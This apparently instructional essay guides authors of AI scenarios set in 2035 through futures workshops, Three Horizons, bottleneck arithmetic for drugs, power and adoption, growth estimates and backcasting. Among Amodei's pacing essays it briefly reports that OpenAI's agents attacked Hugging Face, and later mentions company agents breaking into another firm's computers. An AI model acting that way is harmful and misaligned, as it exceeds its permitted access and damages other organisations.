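In November 2016, 23 people met in Cape Town for three days to turn seeds into visions of southern Africa. *Using futures methods to create transformative spaces* (Pereira, Hichert and colleagues, 2018) describes the workshop. The participants included economists, dancers, a chef and people who ran some of the seeds. Each of the four groups received three dissimilar seeds, usually two local projects and a new global technology. One group had a Cape Town urban think tank, a network of young people in the slow food movement, and artificial intelligence.

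The groups began by imagining each seed as a normal part of life. They drew a futures wheel, a diagram with the seed in the centre, its direct consequences around it and, further out, the consequences of those consequences. They recorded in a matrix how each seed would affect the other two. Each group then invented a picture, a news headline and three statistics from its future, expanded them into a story, and performed it with props and costumes.

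Real seeds tie a story to the present, but they don't make it plausible by themselves. In the AI group's story, a collective superintelligence guides humanity, nation states have disappeared and people pick free food from communal gardens. Another group's story takes place in 2318, after part of the population has left Earth. Maike Hamann, one of the organisers, told the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2020) that the work differed "markedly" from conventional scenarios, which often stay within what is plausible. The groups discussed how their worlds could grow out of the present, but in the final performances some concentrated on how the new world worked and said little about how it came about.

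An author writing about 2035 can use the same exercises over a shorter span. Suppose online public consultation becomes normal. Ministries publish their plans earlier, lobby groups organise their supporters to take part, and governments start to check participants' identities. If cheap AI agents spread at the same time, one person could submit thousands of opinions, and identity checks would become urgent much sooner. An author who considered each seed separately could easily miss this interaction.

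### Three Horizons

The Cape Town groups connected their worlds to the present with a framework called Three Horizons, a graph of how common each way of doing things is over time. The present system starts high and declines as it stops fitting its circumstances. The emerging system starts near zero and eventually dominates. Between them, a transition curve rises and falls as people try out innovations. All three exist from the start, so an author can look for the emerging system in today's small projects.

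*Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) describes how a facilitator takes a group through the method. People discuss what is going wrong now, what they would like instead, where that already exists on a small scale, and which innovations are under way. Finally, they decide which parts of the old system to keep. Optimistic authors often forget this last step. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read its scans still needs someone patients can complain to.

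Innovations in the transition can change the existing system or be absorbed into it. Solar panels could turn households into producers that weaken the large power companies, or those companies could adopt the panels and continue much as before. Online consultation takes some power from a minister who must respond publicly to the results, but if the minister can ignore them, it only provides a cheap opinion poll. An author who includes such an innovation should specify the rule that determines which outcome occurs.

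Sharpe and colleagues had used the framework in about 180 situations, but they say their paper doesn't test whether it works. The framework is a convenient way to organise a discussion. Its smooth curves are not evidence that the present system will decline, so a scenario writer still has to argue for that.

### A procedure for AI

These methods suggest a procedure that an author can follow for an AI scenario:

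1. Collect candidates from several countries and several kinds of organisation.
2. Check that each one works today, preferably with evidence from someone who doesn't run it.
3. Record its scale, yearly cost and funder, with dates, and leave a gap where nobody publishes the figure.
4. State what would have to change for it to grow.
5. Find a comparable project that grew and one that stalled, and try to explain the difference.

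The comparison takes the longest, but it gives the author a reason other than her own enthusiasm to expect the project to grow. The table applies the procedure to four seeds.

| Seed | Who pays | What must change | One that grew | One that stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold database of protein structures | Google DeepMind and a European public laboratory | Drug developers turn predicted structures into tested medicines | Protein Data Bank | US Protein Structure Initiative |
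| Alaska Permanent Fund dividend | A state fund built on oil revenue | Other governments find the money and pass the laws | Norway's oil fund | Alberta's Heritage Fund |
| Online public deliberation in Taiwan | Volunteers and the government | Ministers have to respond to the results | Participatory budgeting | Iceland's crowdsourced constitution |
| Hardware that verifies what AI chips are doing | Chip companies and philanthropists | Outsiders show that it resists tampering, and governments agree what to check | Security chips in personal computers | The Clipper chip |

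AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Its public database opened in July 2021 with about 350,000 structures and had more than 200 million a year later, covering nearly every protein that scientists had catalogued. By October 2024, more than two million people had used AlphaFold. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of structures determined in laboratories that took half a century to pass 200,000.

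The number of entries in AlphaFold's database therefore has little room to grow, and extending that curve to 2035 would not show any effect on health. A better measure is the number of medicines that reached patients because their developers used AlphaFold. Protein structures are useful only if biologists need them. The US government ended its Protein Structure Initiative in 2015, after many biologists had questioned the value of the structures it produced.

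In 2014, civic-minded programmers in Taiwan set up vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online. Its software, Polis, lets people vote on one another's statements and identifies the ones that otherwise opposed groups support. In 2015, vTaiwan helped decide how the government would regulate Uber. By 2018 it had dealt with 26 national issues, most of which led to some official action. But the government was not required to respond, and it used vTaiwan less after 2018.

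The idea survived in other forms. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together 447 people online to discuss fraudulent advertisements. A law passed that summer required platforms to verify their advertisers. A similar process failed in Iceland. Citizens helped draft a constitution online in 2011, and two-thirds of voters in a 2012 referendum supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it.

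Chip verification is the least developed of these projects. Some current AI chips can produce a signed report that lets a remote customer check that the chip is genuine and running approved low-level software. Nobody has yet shown that such reports can prove to a hostile government what a whole data centre is training. That proof would make the slowdown in AI 2040 easier to enforce.

Two earlier chips suggest that data-centre owners could reject verification hardware unless they also gain something from it, such as better protection against theft of their models. Most new personal computers contain a security chip that protects their owners' passwords and files, and Microsoft requires one for Windows 11. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decrypt people's calls. Companies and the public rejected it, and a researcher found a serious flaw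 in its design.

### How fast the Alaska dividend would have to grow

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in its Permanent Fund and pays residents, including children, an equal yearly dividend. In October 2026 it began to pay nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) puts the fund at $91.9 billion. The payments total about $720 million, only about a fifth of the $3.8 billion in the fund's latest yearly transfer to the state.

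If "mattering nationally" means paying $1,200 to each of about 340 million Americans in 2035, it would cost about $410 billion a year. Alaska limits withdrawals from its fund to 5% of the fund's average value. A national fund that followed the same limit and spent every withdrawal on dividends would need about $8.2 trillion, or 89 times the size of Alaska's. A fund that started at Alaska's size would have to grow by 65% a year to reach that in nine years (89^(1/9) ≈ 1.65).

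Norway's fund grew about 31% a year, from 172 billion kroner at the end of 1998 to 2,019 billion at the end of 2007, while the government was depositing large oil revenues and oil prices were rising. A national American fund would need to grow about twice as fast for just as long. Without new deposits, Alaska's fund would reach only about $170 billion by 2035, even if it earned its latest return of 12.42% and paid out 5% every year.

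Congress could start a new fund with tax money instead. If the investments earned 7% a year, it would have to deposit about $680 billion every year for nine years. Paying people the dividend directly would cost far less over that period. In 2020 the US government paid out roughly $270 billion in the first round of pandemic cheques, most of it within a few months of Congress approving them.

So an author who wants a national dividend by 2035 should probably have Congress copy the equal yearly payment and leave out the fund. AI 2040 does something like this by paying its dividend from permit fees. The regional funds in AI Pathways are harder to set up because somebody has to put money into them first, so a fund makes more sense in a scenario about 2060.

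Alberta's experience is a warning that governments can stop paying into such a fund. The Canadian province created its Heritage Fund in 1976, the same year Alaskans voted to create theirs, but it stopped depositing oil revenue in 1987 and never paid a yearly dividend. Alaska's constitution requires deposits, and its residents have a reason to defend the fund because they get a cheque every autumn. Either difference might explain why Alberta stopped its deposits, so an author who borrows the Alaskan model should keep both the required deposits and the dividend.

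### Whether a seed works and whether it can spread

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright studied what he called "real utopias", institutions that people could build now to embody some of their ideals. In *Compass Points* (Wright, 2006), he sets out three tests for them. A proposal is desirable if it would make society better according to stated moral principles. It is viable if, once in place, it would keep producing those benefits without side effects that undermine it. It is achievable if people could put it in place starting from current conditions.

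Wright thought that some desirable ideas are not viable and some viable ones are not achievable. He also noted that viability can depend on local conditions. A generous basic income might last in a country with a strong work ethic or a long-established welfare state but fail in one with neither. A working project is therefore evidence that an idea is viable in one place and at one size, and the claim that it will spread needs separate support.

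Two examples in *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias* (Wright, 2012) show the difference. Mondragon, a group of more than 100 worker-owned co-operatives in Spain's Basque Country, got through the country's economic crisis better than conventional firms. Yet worker co-operatives remain marginal in most market economies. Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's money, began in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre and spread to many others, including districts of Chicago and New York. One likely reason it spread is that a mayor can introduce it with money the city already has, while every new co-operative must find its own capital and customers.

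Wright put viability before achievability because he thought nobody in 2012 could tell what would be achievable by 2040. He added that people are more willing to work for an alternative they believe will last, so evidence that it is viable can make it more achievable. An author writing in 2026 about 2035 has to address achievability from the start, but she can still use Wright's second point in her plot, for example by having a successful trial in one city persuade officials in another.

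The AlphaFold database passes all three tests as a database, but the claim that it leads to better medicine needs separate evidence. Taiwan's deliberations work when officials respond to them. Any government could start similar ones, but a later minister could end them just as easily.

The Alaska dividend has lasted since 1982, but its size depends on a yearly political fight over how much money should go to public services. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022, which included energy relief, to $1,312 in 2023, according to Loria (2026) in *A Stimulus Checks Program That Paid $3,284 in Recent Years Is Coming*.

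Chip verification doesn't fit Wright's order. Congress could require the hardware before anyone has shown that it resists tampering, so verification could be achievable without being viable. A scenario should have the hardware withstand test attacks before the law passes, or show what happens when the law comes first.

### Survivors, small projects and funders

People who collect seeds find projects that are still running. Suppose 200 towns start online consultations in 2020 and ten still hold them in 2026. A collector searching that year finds only those ten, so every project on her list looks durable, though 95% of the original 200 failed. Comparing each seed with one stalled project helps, but it doesn't show how common failure is.

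A better check is to start from an old list, such as all the finalists in a 2016 competition, and count how many are still active and how many have grown. If three out of 60 have grown tenfold, an author whose scenario shows four projects all growing tenfold should give a strong reason for each.

Some projects also succeed because they are small. In Kenya, extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores where a charity ran the scheme but made no measurable difference where the government ran it. Taiwan's 447 participants talked in facilitated small groups and had a ministry's attention, both of which would be hard to provide for hundreds of topics a year.

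A project's effect on people can also change as it grows. Alaska's dividend doesn't appear to have reduced overall employment, but hardly anyone can give up work for $1,200 a year. It is therefore very weak evidence about the effects of the $45,000 that Americans first receive in AI 2040, more than 37 times as much. An author can deal with this by having the project grow in stages and nearly fail at one of them, so that its organisers have to change it. For example, a town's consultation might depend on one gifted moderator until a national course trains others to do her job.

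The choice of seeds can also make a story reflect what funders already like. Bennett and colleagues circulated their form through professional networks, and most of the projects came from North America, Europe and southern Africa. In Cape Town the organisers chose the seeds and most of the guests. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that different seeds would have produced different visions. In some later workshops, participants chose their own seeds.

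AI scenarios have the same problem when their authors take seeds from the grant lists of a few foundations. The four seeds above come from a technology company, an oil state, a government with skilled programmers and a field that relies partly on philanthropy. None of them began with workers who feared for their jobs. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that limited how studios could use AI in scripts. An author can look for such cases in union agreements, court settlements and hospital purchasing rules, and can let a critic of the scenario choose at least one seed.

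## Working out what slows the good outcomes

After choosing her seeds, an author needs to find the binding constraint on each one and estimate how long it will hold that seed back.

### What even a very clever AI has to wait for

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, made the best-known attempt to answer this for AI as a whole. In the essay, which came out in October 2024, he assumes that somebody builds "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He then lists what would still limit it:

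- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the decisions of governments.
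- Physical laws cap what any machine can do, such as how many transistors fit on a chip.

A project that is short of patients or data gains little from more intelligence, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei calls the benefit of extra intelligence its marginal return and suggests estimating it for each task. The return can rise over time because a clever system may find a way around a limit, for example by developing a test on cells to replace a test on animals.

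In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei says he thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He believes talent limits these discoveries, because a few scientists make many of them, often on small budgets, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology could make 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years. He doubts it could make 100 years of progress in one, since experiments take time and build on one another.

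Repeat success is weaker evidence than it seems, because a scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money and better students for the next. The 5–10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, they end between 2033 and 2038, so they may not be over by 2035.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty agrees with much of the list but thinks Amodei passed over the tools that would speed up laboratory work. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. McCarty quotes a biologist whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To catch the problem, a robot would have needed to notice an oily film in the dish. His suggestions include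 bacteria that double in under ten minutes instead of twenty, the kind of small project an author could start a scenario from.

*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite criticism. Its writer doesn't see how anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That is a good point over several decades. But for a workaround to help by 2035, somebody would have to invent it, test it and persuade others to accept it, and each of those steps takes time too.

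### Adding up the steps

The total time for a chain of steps is the sum of each step's usual duration (d) divided by its speed-up (s):

T = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + … + dₙ/sₙ

Suppose a medicine normally needs 4 years of discovery, 6 of trials, 1 of approval and 4 of roll-out, or 15 years in total. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total is 0.4 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 11.4 years, and even instant discovery would only reduce it to 11. The table adds faster trials and shows when the medicine would be generally available to patients if discovery began in January 2027.

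| Speed-up | Discovery | Trials | Approval | Roll-out | Total years | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 15 | January 2042 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 11.4 | Mid-2038 |
| Trials also twice as fast | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8.4 | Mid-2035 |
| Trials six times as fast instead | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6.4 | Mid-2033 |

An author can find the main constraint by doubling the speed of one step at a time and comparing how much time each change saves. In the 15-year version, doubling the speed of trials saves 3 years, compared with 2 years each for discovery and roll-out and half a year for approval, so trials are the main constraint. Once trials take only a year, roll-out becomes the main constraint and faster laboratories hardly matter, so the author has to repeat the test after every improvement in the story.

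The formula holds only if each step starts after the previous one ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies manufactured vaccines while trials were still running, so the total time was shorter than the sum of the steps. A scenario can overlap these steps too if someone in it agrees to pay for doses that may prove useless.

### Better drugs and faster trials

Amodei expects better drugs to make trials faster. Many trials are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well might need 330 patients instead of 3,000. Regulators also move faster when a drug is clearly effective.

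Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), criticises his later speculation that trials might take one year. She distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised that to 50%, a company would need to test an average of two drugs for each success instead of ten. This would save a lot of money, but the successful drug's trials could take as long as before.

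Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is her best example. Tests on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with an average of 58% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage development. Researchers have to wait for patients to break bones, so a final trial typically follows 10,000–16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Researchers running the large tuberculosis vaccine trial now under way likewise have to wait for people to fall ill.

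One remedy is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density could serve this purpose for osteoporosis, but the effort to get it officially accepted took 12 years. According to Teslo, this was less because of the science than because companies held the trial data separately, few had a reason to pay for a measure their competitors could use, and the official process was long and unclear.

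The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts early measurements, which shorten trials, in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. Trial length therefore affects which diseases companies work on. An optimistic scenario can more plausibly include a new leukaemia drug by 2035 than a proven treatment for ageing.

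Others who work on drug development agree that discovery isn't the main difficulty. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at a company that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, takes this view in *AI After Drug Development*. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes start-ups that are trying to make trials cheaper. Eroom's law is the finding that the cost of bringing a new drug to market doubles about every nine years. Its name is Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) spelled backwards. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* dates the trend to the 1950s. Over 60 years, that is a hundredfold increase, even though scientists' tools improved enormously.

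### What Amodei has written since

Amodei has moved closer to his critics on how much delay to expect. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) keeps his definition of powerful AI but discusses its dangers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he expected human-level AI within two years but a slower spread through society. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called that spread "fast, but not infinitely fast". He noted that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach people, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine.

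By June, Amodei was arguing for new rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug typically takes 7–8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and that AI will overload that process. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or computer-generated comparison groups in place of some patients. Like Teslo, he also wants more surrogate endpoints.

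In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) repeated Amodei's hope that AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years. But he now wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies and, if possible, a wider international agreement. He thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated November, also proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still rejects a pause.

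A slowdown would delay only the steps that depend on better AI. A drug that enters trials in 2027 needs patients and money rather than a stronger model, so a two-year slowdown might not delay it. A cure that depends on discoveries by powerful AI would come two years later. An author can therefore include both a slowdown and new medicines in 2035 if most of the medicines are already in development.

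### Electricity, grid connections and chips

*Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, April 2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. Its central projection is 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 in 2035, and its other cases for 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700. The growth in the central case from 2024 to 2035 equals the output of about 90 one-gigawatt power stations running nonstop. A scenario in which data centres use 3,000 TWh in 2035 far exceeds the agency's highest case, so its author would need to explain where the power comes from.

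Getting power to a particular place is a bigger problem than the total amount needed. The IEA reports that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies and that grid delays threaten about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* series found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically waited nearly five years between requesting a grid connection and starting to operate, up from under two years in 2008. Some data centres avoid the wait by burning gas on site, which a scenario should count as a drawback.

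Chip sales have grown quickly. Fortune reports in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) that the company's revenue rose 106% in a year, although higher prices can raise revenue without more chips being sold. New chip factories take years to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. At that pace, a factory that isn't under construction by 2031 will add very little to the chip supply by 2035.

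These limits affect training and running AI, but not every outcome that AI helps with. A writer whose story is about one hospital's scan-reading model can mostly ignore them.

### Regulators, permits and courts

In the drug calculation, approval always takes one year, but faster discovery can make approval slower. Suppose a regulator receives 50 drug applications a year and can review all of them. If AI doubles the number of applications and the regulator hires no more reviewers, the backlog grows by 50 drugs a year. After three years, a new application waits three extra years, so approval takes four years instead of one. Even with discovery ten times faster, the medicine would then take 14.4 years, and the wait for approval would cancel nearly all the time AI saved.

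Governments could reduce review delays by hiring more reviewers or dropping duplicate reviews. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the organisers have notified the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In the United States, researchers normally need to apply to the FDA as well. Industry leaders told Teslo in informal interviews that Australian sites start trials about twice as fast. The reform would shorten only the early part of a six-year process, but other governments could copy a system that already exists.

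Permits can take longer than construction. The developers of SunZia, a power line in the American Southwest, spent about 17 years on planning and permits before starting construction in 2023. Courts have a similar problem because AI can draft a claim in minutes but a judge still has to hear it. In England and Wales, Ministry of Justice figures showed nearly 80,000 criminal cases waiting in the Crown Court in late 2025, about twice as many as before the pandemic. A scenario in which AI gives everyone a lawyer also needs more judges, or a simpler way to settle small disputes.

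### Firms that adopt slowly

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% used it to produce goods or services, and two years later about 10% did. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the new question. Joining the two series into one line will greatly exaggerate the speed of adoption.

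If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach about 78% at the end of 2035. If it follows an S-shaped curve fitted to the same two figures, it will reach about 90%. Both estimates are rough, since two figures can't establish a trend. They are also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm may count as a user when one employee drafts letters with a chatbot.

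Amodei told Patel that a product sold to a large company has to pass security and legal checks, senior managers have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and somebody has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Better AI might shorten some of this, but people still have to change how they work. A scenario in which every firm reorganises within a year of a new model's release needs a reason, such as competitors already taking those firms' customers.

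### People who can block a change

People who lose from a change that benefits most others can delay it if they control something it needs. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their new contract restricts automation and bars fully automated equipment until 2030. An author who wants automated ports in 2035 therefore knows who opposes them and when the next negotiation is due.

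Small groups often win because each member has more at stake. Suppose automation saves 100 million shoppers $5 a year each and costs 10,000 workers $30,000 each. The shoppers gain $500 million a year and the workers lose $300 million, but hardly anyone will campaign over $5, while nearly all the workers will campaign over $30,000. Paying the workers in full would still leave shoppers $200 million better off. The scenario has to show who collects the money for the workers and why they believe they will receive it.

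Local opposition slows data centres too. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In his June essay, Amodei treats this opposition mostly as an outlet for wider fears about the economy. If he is right, lower electricity bills alone won't end it.

He is more hopeful about medicine because individuals usually choose new treatments for themselves, whereas nuclear power depended on collective political decisions. An author can apply this distinction to any technology by asking who can refuse it and whether one refusal stops everyone else from using it.

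Governments can also block a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of rival companies supported Amodei's pacing proposal, but President Trump rejected it and Chinese state media called it an attempt to exclude China. An author who assumes a coordinated slowdown should therefore list it among her granted assumptions.

### Why growth estimates differ so much

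Estimates of AI's effect on the economy range from almost nothing to a new industrial revolution. Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is near the bottom. He starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. He assumes that companies can profitably automate 23% of that work within ten years and save about 14.4% of the cost of each task. Multiplying the three percentages gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

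The result depends on inputs that capable agents could change. If companies automated 80% of the affected work and saved half the cost, the same multiplication would give 8%. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which most optimistic scenarios depend on.

Other economists allow for much stronger AI but expect "weak links" to hold it back. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. The shuttle would have broken apart even if every other part had been perfect. Similarly, desktop computers have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users aren't 100 million times more productive.

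The formula for the medicine also shows how weak links limit an economy. Suppose everything people make needs a fixed mix of tasks, and workers move to the remaining tasks when AI takes over theirs. If AI does 30% of the work instantly and at no cost, output rises by 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). If it does 90%, output is ten times as large, and at 99% it is a hundred times as large. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Real businesses can often replace one task with another, so the gains from partial automation would be larger.

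Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a more detailed model from American data. They found that, within a given task, machines' productivity had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They estimate that about half of past growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their results include output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might not be visible until after 2100. Jones and Tonetti warn that their draft is preliminary and the numbers may change.

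They also consider a much faster case, in which all technology improves as fast as computer chips. Growth then reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger himself expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for growth about ten times faster than today's. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can replace people in most kinds of work, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. If automation is slow, its effects spread over many years and growth never explodes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

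| Source | Effect | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | Companies profitably automate less than 5% of work |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow result | Output 4% higher by 2040 | Tasks that people still do hold back the rest |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | 13% growth a year by 2040 | Technology everywhere improves as fast as chips |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% growth a year by 2040 | Automation comes much sooner |
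| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | Growth about ten times today's rate is plausible | AI can replace people in most work |

The gap is mainly about how much work will still need people, how easily businesses can do without that work, and how soon machines take over the rest. An author answers part of this when she chooses how capable AI is in 2035. If her AI does most office work but few robots exist, she can't also use the 50% growth in AI 2040, where machines do most physical work too. Models also leave things out. *GATE* (2025), which simulates AI automation, uses a single fixed number for how well AI and human work substitute for each other, and omits laws that would reserve jobs such as judge or lawyer for humans.

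Growth targets for poor countries need the same check. In his 2024 essay, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" of 20% growth a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5–10 years. His starting figure of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's, which is about $13,000. If the 20% is growth in total income and the population grows by 2.5% a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

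Weak links slow AI's benefits more than its harms. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that an attacker needs to break only one link, such as a bank's software, while an economy needs nearly all of its links to improve. An optimistic author should therefore expect some of AI's dangers to arrive before most of its benefits, and should put defences against them early in her timeline.

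### A table to fill in

The author can now write one row for each outcome she wants. The evidence needs a date and a source, as in the baseline. The last column should name a change that a person or organisation could make, because "better AI" will rarely shorten a step that is slow for other reasons. The final row lists the questions to ask about her own outcomes.

| Outcome by 2035 | Slowest step | Evidence | What could shorten it |
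|---|---|---|---|
| A new osteoporosis drug | Waiting for fractures in the final trial | Trials follow 10,000–16,000 people for three to five years | Regulators let companies measure bone density instead |
| A large data centre for public research | Getting power to the site | New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies | The owner chooses a site with spare capacity and agrees to cut its use at peak times |
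| AI in most small firms | Reorganising the work | 22% of US firms reported any use in 2026 | Trade associations test tools and train staff for their members |
| Automated ports on the US East Coast | Agreement with the dockworkers | Their contract bars full automation until 2030 | Port owners guarantee workers a share of the savings |
| The author's own outcome | Which step saves the most time if it runs twice as fast? | Who measured it, and when? | Who could change it, and why would they? |

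## Writing the path from today to 2035

Once an author knows which steps take longest, she has to order the events so that each makes the next possible. The usual way is to work backwards from 2035, then read the result forwards from today.

### Where backcasting comes from

In the 1970s the American energy analyst Amory Lovins began to work backwards from energy futures he thought desirable. John Robinson developed this into a method in 1982 and called it "energy backcasting". Most planners at the time instead extended the recent growth in demand and asked how many power stations would meet it. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades before the 1973 oil shock. At that rate, a country needs more than five times as much power after 25 years (1.07^25 ≈ 5.4), which is hard to supply without many large coal and nuclear stations.

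Lovins argued that future demand depends mainly on today's policies, so a government that takes demand as given is partly forecasting its own decisions. He described a society that used less energy and got more of it from renewable sources, then looked for policies that would lead there. Wilson, Tansey and Leroy explain in *Integrated Backcasting* that early backcasting studies took a future that experts wanted and analysed how feasible it was. Robinson later proposed backcasting for national studies of environment and development. He wanted it to show governments how feasible different futures were and what each would mean for society, not to give them a blueprint.

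Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, adapt Robinson's 1990 outline into seven steps:

1. Decide the purpose, the period and the number of scenarios.
2. Turn the aims into measurable targets.
3. Describe the present system.
4. State the outside conditions, such as population growth and fuel prices.
5. Build the scenario, including its mid-points, and revise it until it is consistent.
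6. Work out which policies it needs and who would have to behave differently.
7. Compare its effects with the targets, and go back if they don't match.

Geurs and van Wee used these steps in a study of Dutch transport, with a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 80% from the 1990 level by 2030. Starting in 1990, the country could have met the target by cutting emissions by about 4% a year. Instead, emissions had risen by about 30% by 2000, so meeting the same target required cuts of about 6% a year. They also note that replacing all the vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft in use takes at least 15 to 30 years. A technology that every vehicle needs in 2030 therefore has to be in every new one by 2015 at the latest.

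In their view, Robinson's outline and most later studies neglect the years between the start and the target. Many AI scenarios have the same weakness.

The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg wrote in 1996 that backcasting suits complex, persistent problems that need major change. Present trends should be part of the cause, as should costs that fall on people outside the market. The period should be long enough for people to choose something very different.

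AI fits most of this description. Competition between developers is a strong trend and a source of danger, and when a company's agents break into another firm's computers, outsiders bear some of the harm. But Robinson designed the method for periods of 20 to 100 years, and 2035 is only nine years away. That leaves less time to replace institutions, so the path to 2035 will depend more on existing ones.

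Some outcomes don't need backcasting. The Swedish transport researchers Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson suggested comparing the desired future with ordinary forecasts first, and working backwards only if the forecasts fall short of it. Cheap translation between major languages will probably arrive by 2035 without anyone planning for it, so an author can include it without working backwards from it.

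### Backwards to an action, then forwards again

The earlier example of hospitals that pool their scans shows how to work backward from 2035. The author decides what the world looks like at the end of 2035, then asks what must already be true in 2033 for that to happen. She asks the same question about 2030, and continues until she reaches something a particular person could do now.

| Date | What must already be true |
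|---|---|
| End of 2035 | Every public hospital in the country uses a publicly owned model that finds cancers earlier |
| 2033 | The regulator has approved the model, and the hospitals have money to install it |
| 2030 | Researchers have trained the model on pooled scans and opened a large trial |
| 2028 | The health minister has ordered the hospitals to share their scans |
| Early 2027 | The heads of radiology at three hospitals have agreed on a file format and a patient consent form |

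The last row is a good place to stop because three people could reach that agreement without a new law or much money. If the table stopped at the minister's order, the story could begin only with a minister's decision.

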